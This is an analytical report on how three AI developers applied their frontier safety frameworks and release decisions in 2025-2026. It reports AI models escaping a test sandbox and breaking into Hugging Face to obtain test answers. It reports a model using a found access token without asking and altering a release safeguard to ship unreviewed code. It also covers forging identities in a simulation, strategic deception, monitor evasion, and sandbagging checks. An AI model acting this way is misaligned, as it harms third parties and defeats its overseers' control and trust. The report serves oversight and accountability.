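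Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is costly, which weakens the claim that the company will always put the race first. It only partly answers the critics, because they object to building self-improving AI, and a company can do that with models it never sells. Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hoped to formalise. Until it does, the written rule lets the chief executive and the RSO end the pause on their own judgment, unless their case for ending it rests largely on marginal risk.

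### Anthropic's answers to the five questions

1. **Who decides, and who appoints them?** The chief executive and the RSO decide. The RSO is an employee, and the policy does not specify who makes the appointment.
2. **How definite is the standard?** Anthropic has a fixed minimum for biological safeguards and a numerical threshold for AI research, but no limit on acceptable risk.
3. **Can anyone not answerable to the chief executive block a release beforehand?** The Trust can refuse approval when the case relies heavily on marginal risk. For other releases it has no veto.
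4. **Do outsiders see the evidence before the decision?** Some usually comment on a draft, but a compulsory review can start after the decision.
5. **Can the decider rewrite the rule?** The chief executive and RSO can only propose changes, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. This has not made the rule hard to change. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of them revised the threshold for automated research that it went on to meet in November.

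## How OpenAI applied its rule in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, after deciding that one of the framework's safeguards did not apply. In September it released Astra, its first Critical model, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out that level of danger. OpenAI judged its own compliance both times and does not appear to have named the person who made either final decision.

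### The February dispute over a missing safeguard

GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model that can carry out long tasks involving research and software tools. OpenAI released it on 5 February 2026 with a safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*.

As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, cybersecurity is the only category in version 2 of the framework where a High rating triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model deceiving its developers or acting against their intentions. GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore the first model to which this requirement could apply.

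The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI argued that the framework requires them only for a model that has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

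The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. Its table of thresholds has one column for the risk and another for the safeguards, and the words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column. That column describes how a model that is good at hacking and can also act alone might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitors. If the danger depends on both abilities, a safeguard against it would add little protection when a model has only one.

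But the safeguards column has no such condition. It requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of any model that is High in cybersecurity. A second table is less clear. Under long-range autonomy, it requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. This could mean every High model, or only those that are also autonomous. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode thought the documents were unambiguous.

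OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the system card. It therefore published its interpretation at the same time as the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release.

OpenAI's reading of the rule still required someone to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reasonable ground for doubt, though a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a model could carry out a long cyberattack alone.

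OpenAI interpreted its own rule, as any company must, but it also chose the tests that decided whether its exception applied, and its own advisory group confirmed the result. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

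### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July two OpenAI models escaped from a locked-down test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

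The incident revived the February dispute. The two models reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The harm came from work inside the company, where the disputed safeguards were supposed to help, but the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier and weaker model.

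Constantin reported that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also turned off its production safeguards, the protections it applies for customers, for the test. It concluded from later testing that those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

A second question was whether the models had already reached the Critical threshold. A model does so if it meets either of two conditions:

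- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quoted several experts who thought the incident fitted this description. Johnston thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he noted that the flaws they used might not satisfy the phrase "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

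OpenAI wrote in August that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical. OpenAI therefore never publicly gave the Critical label to the unreleased model that took part in the attack. It may have had good technical reasons, but outsiders had no way to contest the finding.

### Astra from first warning to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra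 as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run and "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold. Other Astra training and testing continued because it met the new requirements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

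On the same day, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, OpenAI announced its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model on 3 September.

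When OpenAI released Astra, it at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to extend this access to more defenders later. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company acknowledged the limits would also hinder some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

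Version 2 required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI continued developing Astra and stopped only the work that fell short of its new security requirements.

The two-week pause in training may not have been the halt that the framework required, either. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, covered "certain frontier training" and gave the company time to harden its training systems. The pause may have begun before anyone concluded that Astra might be Critical.

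Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends partly on when the duty to halt began. On a cautious reading, it began on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out Critical capability. OpenAI has treated earlier models as High on that kind of evidence. If it had taken the same approach here, it would have had to stop all work on Astra until it had specified the safeguards.

On a narrower reading, the duty began only when OpenAI formally determined that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had already put its new requirements into effect when it announced that finding, and it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post. It therefore never publicly held that Astra was Critical and still lacked adequate safeguards.

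It is also unclear what counts as specifying a Critical standard. OpenAI can argue that its August requirements were such a standard, since version 2 does not require it to publish one. The requirements were quite detailed, but in its posts OpenAI mostly lists types of protection, without explaining how well each has to work before a Critical model can proceed. Version 2 has an appendix of example safeguards for High models, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent for Critical ones.

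OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but it did not do so in time. It announced the rewrite 14 days before it placed Astra at the threshold, and then judged Astra under the 2025 text. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it had good reason not to rush out a new one in two weeks. But it could have finished the new framework before releasing Astra.

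### The two figures behind the announcement

OpenAI's 1 September announcement gave two main figures for the improvement in Astra's behaviour. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test with planted targets, known as honeypots, Astra never tried to attack them, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the refusal figures come from a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI had AI attackers write. The prompts had to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI then tried them on Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is therefore partly due to how OpenAI built the test. Astra might have learned during training to recognise these attackers, so OpenAI took half the prompts from one it had kept out of Astra's training data, which makes the improvement more convincing.

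About one prompt in 12 (8.5%) still got past Astra. The test covers only the model. In normal use, separate classifiers also screen conversations and can block answers, so 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed against the product. OpenAI does not appear to have published its efficacy threshold for refusals, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was well above the requirement or barely met it.

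For the honeypot test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. It planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system, where a model could get it only by attacking something outside its task. The system card puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of substantial attacks on the planted target at 55.4% at its highest reasoning setting, slightly below the 56% in the announcement. Astra made no such attacks and solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately.

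This was a sensible test to run after the incident, and OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots designed to match it. But the test used only two planted services and one kind of task. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, noting that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

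In a broader test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra found a secret access token and used it to read workplace messages without asking. In another, it altered a safeguard on software releases so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

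### What outside testers saw

Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI summarised their findings in the system card.

| Tester | Subject of the test | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Attacks on outside targets during simulated cyber tests | Attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out | Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation |
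| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Three days of testing, and frequent signs that Astra knew it was a test |
| Irregular, a security company | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 86 of 226 challenges solved, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | These tests measured capability, not safeguards |
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Refusal of harmful requests about biology | 82.9% refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers that count as failures vary in how dangerous they are |
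| Four private testing organisations | Jailbreaks | None that met OpenAI's criteria for severity | OpenAI set the criteria |

The UK institute's result is the hardest to reconcile with that of OpenAI's honeypot test. Both tests look for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, where a model struggling with a hard problem goes after something outside its task. Astra never did this in OpenAI's test, but in the institute's simulation it sometimes wrote malicious code for outside software projects and invented identities to get developers to accept it. Clear instructions reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4%, but people don't always give them.

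Astra may have attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation. The institute accepted that this would make its result much weaker evidence about real settings. It also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a weak safeguard.

Apollo was cautious for a similar reason. Between 41% and 51% of Astra's samples, depending on the setting, included a statement that it might be taking a test. Because of this and the short time it had, Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

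OpenAI rated Astra's capability as Critical, although one tester's results might have supported a lower rating, which would have required fewer safeguards. That tester, Irregular, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But in tests by OpenAI's own experts, Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system without their guidance, and OpenAI gave these results enough weight to choose the higher rating.

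The outsiders tested the model and some of its safeguards, and OpenAI showed its biological threat scenarios to selected third parties. OpenAI does not appear to have asked any outsider to review its full case that the safeguards were sufficient. The UK institute could not complete some of the tests it wanted to run on how well monitors can oversee Astra, and it said its testing time was limited.

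### A model that is harder to monitor

Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that this monitoring works less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and the model can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to.

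OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was less likely to misbehave in the first place. The company regards good alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. Monitors that were also given the model's actions did much better than those given only its reasoning, and caught every attack in one test.

That defence is fair but incomplete, because the two protections aren't independent. Testers read a model's reasoning partly to learn whether the model is behaving well only because it suspects a test. If the reasoning becomes less informative, good test results become harder to interpret, and OpenAI was relying on those results to make up for the weaker monitoring.

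OpenAI wrote in the system card that it would not accept further decline in how well its models can be monitored "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not state the limit, so if the next model is even harder to monitor, OpenAI will decide whether the limit has been passed.

### Who declared the safeguards sufficient

The system card covers the decision in one sentence. OpenAI wrote that its internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

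This indicates that OpenAI followed the procedure in version 2. The wording suggests that the SAG supported the release, but OpenAI did not publish the SAG's recommendation. The SAG might have endorsed the launch as it stood or asked for the restrictions on advanced cybersecurity work. The card does not appear to mention any dissent, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish disagreements.

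OpenAI did not say whether the chief executive or a designee made the decision on Astra. The announcement of 1 September used "we believe", and Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, and Fouad Matin, a researcher, explained it to reporters. Neither the announcement nor the sentence in the system card mentions the SSC, so it is also unclear whether the committee approved the release, chose not to intervene or was only briefed.

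OpenAI had also reorganised the work that produces the SAG's evidence, though accounts differ on what happened to its Preparedness team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes both accounts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams at the end of July. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI responded.

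The two accounts agree that different people are responsible for different risks. Constantin worried that no single team now sees all the risks together. Jain still oversees the whole, which partly addresses this concern. The change came at an awkward time, shortly after the Hugging Face attack and about a week before the first warning on Astra. No public evidence shows that it harmed the Astra assessment, and the system card is long and openly describes several weaknesses. But outsiders can't tell whether the people assessing Astra were as independent of its developers as the old team was.

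### How much restraint the pauses show

The pauses were probably expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It acted on Astra before it was sure of the danger, and it held back its largest training run while competitors were free to continue theirs. These decisions suggest that OpenAI treated its framework as more than a formality.

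The delay to Astra itself is harder to assess. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a launch date before then, so outsiders have no planned date to compare with 3 September. Some of the work, such as repairing a test environment that models had just escaped, would have been necessary for ordinary security reasons even without a safety framework.

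OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was broad, although the breach seems to have been limited. The breach came only about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its large training run on the basis of new safety and security requirements, so its confidence in August that it could contain its models in training was at least partly misplaced. During the pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. It now runs frontier training without live internet access.

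The September pause did not cover new products. On 22 September OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it launched a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. These releases were consistent with the pause, because a leak in a research environment doesn't mean that the safeguards on a finished product have failed. But they make the pause better evidence that OpenAI is willing to delay research than that it would hold back a product.

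OpenAI has not made clear who ordered any of these pauses or who had to agree before work resumed. If the SAG or the SSC insisted on them, the pauses are evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can slow the company down. But Altman may have chosen them freely, in which case they are evidence that he was cautious in 2026, and a less cautious chief executive could have continued the work.

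## How Google DeepMind applied its rule to Gemini models

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 after concluding that the model had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The unnamed governance function therefore had no residual risk to accept at a CCL. Google came to the same conclusion about the Gemini 2.5 models, although it was unsure about one of them at first. In these cases, the decisive judgment was the technical finding that the model had not reached a CCL.

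### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without its usual safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google did not answer some of their questions. A briefing by the campaign group PauseAI, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, made a similar charge about the commitments Google had signed at the Seoul summit.

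By 9 May, Google had published a short model card, a summary of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google therefore dated the model's release from general availability, while its critics dated it from the day the public could first use the model. The critics had the better argument, because people can misuse a model even when it is labelled a preview.

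However, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's own framework, then in force, allowed this because it required approval of a safety case only before general availability. Version 3.0 changed the rule in September, so the company could no longer postpone the decision by releasing a preview.

### The threshold Google could not rule out

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, just below the CCL. So did Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August.

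Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself. In November, Google DeepMind wrote in its Gemini 3 Pro report that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed Deep Think was below the CCL, but it did not describe the analysis.

Among the models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think appears to have come closest to needing a decision to accept risk at a CCL. But Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a safety case for Deep Think's CBRN risk or disclosed whether any governance body considered one. The company has published a safety case connected with Gemini 2.5, but it is unclear whether it used that safety case in deciding to release the model or wrote it only as exploratory research.

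### What the tests of Gemini 3 Pro found

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 of its framework, which had no Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs).

| Area | Main results | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but usually too little new detail to help attackers with low to medium resources | Below the alert threshold |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 older hard challenges solved, and none of 13 newer ones | Above the alert threshold, below the CCL |
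| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than written arguments on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below the alert threshold |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 on some research tasks, with a low overall score | Well below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved | Below both CCLs |

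Because the model was below every CCL, Google DeepMind judged it acceptable to release, and its report does not include a safety case. The company still launched the model with safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse as a precaution. It wrote that red teams continually test these safeguards by attacking them, but it gave no figures for how often the attacks succeed.

Google DeepMind found that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold and Gemini 3 Pro had not, although Gemini 3 Pro did better on a test of planning DNA cloning and about as well on one about solving problems in a virology laboratory. Google DeepMind had changed its method between the two assessments. For Gemini 3 Pro, it estimated the additional harm the model might cause in the world instead of concentrating on its abilities alone.

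This is a better way to measure risk, if the estimates are good. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time, and that its answers on biology and chemistry lacked correct step-by-step instructions. Google DeepMind also drew on early results from a laboratory trial with novices, although that trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it acknowledged that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain". A reader can't tell from the report how much of the new finding came from evidence about the model and how much from the change of method.

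### A borderline result in cybersecurity

Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years to work out how much help a model would have to give attackers to reach the CCL. It asked experts how much each stage of an attack had cost the attackers and how much of that work AI might do.

Staff then gave Gemini 3 Pro challenges based on the skills those attacks required, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It found an unintended shortcut on two of those 11, but the experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. This score put the model above the alert threshold.

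Google DeepMind had expected these challenges to become too easy, so it had developed a harder set with an outside company. Each new challenge simulates a whole attack, in which the model might have to find a way into a network, exploit a flaw, map the machines inside and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges, and Google DeepMind concluded from these preliminary results that the model was below the CCL.

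There are good reasons to accept the conclusion. The new challenges are more realistic, the experts had been strict in counting the shortcuts, and outside testers also found that the model struggled with hard tasks. But the CCL is about how much a model helps an attacker, and an attacker can do some of the work. A model that completes only the first four of an attack's five stages scores zero on the new test, though a skilled criminal could complete the last stage and save most of the cost. Google DeepMind did not publish how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each challenge, which would have helped to show whether it could give attackers this kind of partial help.

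Thirteen challenges are also a small sample. If they were a random selection of realistic attacks, a model that could complete one in five of them would still fail all 13 about one time in 18.

If the same experts had decided from the same scores that they could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, version 3.0 would have called for a safety case and a review by the governance function. The model would have been no more dangerous, and many of its safeguards might have been the same, since Google DeepMind had already applied some as a precaution. But someone would have had to write down why the safeguards were sufficient, and someone else would have had to accept the argument.

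The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also fell short of the cyber CCL, though it reached the alert threshold, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents. In July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed only one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

### What outside testers did

Outside groups tested Gemini 3 Pro in every area, using methods they chose themselves. They worked on a slightly earlier version of the model, which Google DeepMind judged close enough to the final one. Most of their results agreed with the company's:

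- In chemistry and biology, the model saved time for people with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes made things worse for them.
- On radiological and nuclear risks, testers rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.
- In about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, few answers were overtly harmful.
- It was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, but could not reliably complete complicated sabotage.

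The most troubling finding from testing was that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts agreed that users might occasionally encounter such deception, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation.

That answer is reasonable for a model that solved only one of four stealth challenges. It also means that Google DeepMind accepted a known tendency to deceive because the model's test scores were low, and those scores are useful only if the model was trying. The company looked for sandbagging and found none, though Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment. The same answer will not work for a later model that scores much higher on stealth.

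Google DeepMind did not name the testers in its report. One objection, made on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, was that named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts on the day of release. Three months later, Google named some of them in its annual progress report. The UK AI Security Institute had early access, and Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode were among the independent evaluators. Google did not say which of them produced which results, so it remains unclear who found the deception. Google DeepMind wrote that the outside findings "informed" its decision about the CCLs, but it did not say it had asked any tester whether the model should be released.

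### When Gemini broke into real companies

In May 2026, Gemini models broke into the servers of three companies during a cybersecurity test run for Google by Irregular, the security company that later tested OpenAI's Astra. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the test was apparently misconfigured, which let the models reach the open internet. The models reportedly took no data.

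The public learned of this in September, when Google confirmed details that the Wall Street Journal had reported. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few leading AI companies without a disclosed security lapse.

Google does not appear to have announced that the incident changed its assessment of any model. It may not have needed to, since the mistake in the setup was human and breaking into three servers is far from severe harm if they were poorly defended. Still, the incident was evidence about what Gemini could do against real targets, and Google DeepMind had relied on simulated attacks when it placed Gemini 3 Pro below the cyber CCL. It would have been useful to know whether the models in the May test did anything that the simulations suggested they could not.

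Google DeepMind's rule doesn't guarantee such a review. The duty to send material changes back to the governance function applies to safety cases, and a model below every CCL doesn't need a safety case. An incident that cast doubt on the original finding could therefore stay with the staff who made that finding.

### Gemini 4 and a fuller report

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. Trusted cyber defenders got it first, without its cybersecurity guardrails, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026), published on 1 October. Developers, businesses and the public got access on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

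Restricting a model to vetted defenders is a safeguard, and it makes sense to let them look for flaws before attackers can. But if the model they use has no guardrails, safety depends on Google choosing them well and on nobody stealing their access. Google might have used the framework's exception for small private releases, or it might already have finished the full assessment.

Google published its safety account much more promptly than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach two hours after the general release was announced, though nearly two weeks after the first defenders had received the model.

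Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also far longer than the 25-page report on Gemini 3 Pro. It assesses Argon against both the TCL and the CCL for CBRN weapons, and both kinds of threshold for loss of control. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Those findings would put Argon below the two CCLs for AI research.

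The report also has a chapter on how well the misuse safeguards work, covering the range of harmful requests they catch and how well they resist jailbreaks. A residual risk assessment needs this kind of evidence. The chapter doesn't by itself mean that Argon had reached a CCL, since Google had put safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro without finding that it had reached one. For loss of control, Google lists the key assumptions behind its assessment, so a critic can challenge a particular assumption instead of the whole conclusion.

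Google announced Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, described it as the company's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. Google made it generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google called Carbon its "next frontier model", so version 3.1 required staff to make a new full assessment and judge the cyber threshold again only weeks after judging it for Argon.

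### Whether anyone has accepted risk at a CCL

There appears to be no public record of the governance function accepting residual risk at a CCL for the models from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't mean that the function was careless or inactive, because models below every threshold skip that step. After a long run of such models, outsiders can't tell how much risk the function would accept, or whether it would ever refuse.

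Argon and Carbon are stronger candidates because Google advertised their cyber abilities and held Argon back from the public at first. If either model reached the cyber CCL, the governance function had to accept the remaining risk, based on a safety case, before the general release.

Google DeepMind has some incentive to find that a model is below a CCL, since the finding spares it a safety case, an additional approval and a recommended level of security. Evidence suggests that it doesn't always act on this incentive. It recorded its doubts about Deep Think when it could have left them out, and it built harder cyber tests while the old ones were still useful. But the experts who decide whether a model has reached a CCL work for the same company as the people who gain from a finding that it hasn't, and no outsider has to agree with them.

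The Gemini 3 Pro report explains the technical reasoning in some detail, including the number of attempts at each challenge and examples of the model's private reasoning. It devotes only one sentence to the approval, stating that the launch was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes". Google DeepMind did not disclose who approved the launch, whether the experts who judged the cyber result took part, or whether anyone objected. OpenAI's account of the Astra decision was also brief, but it was more informative because it mentioned the advisory group.

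## How outside assessors compare the developers

Outside assessors generally place Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on governance, and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind. None of the main comparisons identifies a developer that lets an outsider block a release.

The assessors work mostly from the developers' published frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all replaced theirs since some of the assessors scored them, so each score needs a date.

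### What METR counted

For the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked the frameworks of twelve companies for nine elements and gave no scores. Nine companies set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions on accountability, which METR describes as intentions to set up internal and external oversight.

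A count like this is hard to dispute, but it groups very different arrangements together. Google DeepMind's unnamed governance function and Naver's board both count as accountability. The count also goes out of date quickly. METR recorded Anthropic's conditions for halting development from version 2.2 of its policy, and two months later Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop.

### SaferAI's scores

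*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies. The team, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, drew 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if the framework never mentions it, to 100%. Governance makes up a quarter of the total.

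Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%, but they were much further apart on governance, at 49% and 35%. G42 scored 38% on governance and Google DeepMind 11%, below the median of 20%. The study's discussion gives slightly different governance figures for some companies, but the order of these four is the same.

| Governance criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
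| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | G42 and Cohere 25% |
| Committee that advises management | 10% | 90% | Meta and Naver 25% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% | G42 and NVIDIA 50% |
| Board committee overseeing risk | 25% | 90% | Naver 90% |
| Oversight body beyond the board | 75% | 0% | Google DeepMind 10% |
| Outside audit | 75% | 50% | G42 90% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% | Microsoft and xAI 75% |

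Anthropic's lead depends on which of these criteria are included. OpenAI comes first if only challenge to management, board oversight and outside audit are counted equally, averaging 63% to Anthropic's 42%. Adding a fourth criterion, an oversight body beyond the board, puts Anthropic ahead by 50% to 48% because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Some of the scores no longer fit the companies' rules. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they gave OpenAI's board committee 90% for its right to review decisions and did not count the power to halt releases, which OpenAI promised two attorneys general the committee would have. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, under which the Trust received the evidence before a deployment went ahead, but under the current version the Trust usually hears afterwards. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere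 with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic would probably earn some credit now, because it lets reviewers publish their criticism when a review is compulsory.

The study also measures whether a framework contains a provision, not whether the provision is good, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI was one of six companies that scored 75% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and its explanation is that the chief executive decides. The score is fair as a measure of clarity, but it is a poor guide to how independent the decision is.

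A developer's score can change just because the wording of its framework changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance*, a July 2025 grading sheet with nearly the same criteria as Stelling and colleagues use, gave Google DeepMind 16% for governance. Two months later, the company removed the names of its three review councils from its framework, and Stelling and colleagues lowered its score on the criterion of having an advisory committee, though the same people may still have been reviewing the same models.

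### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' conduct as well as their written rules. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The experts could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

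| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Governance & Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |

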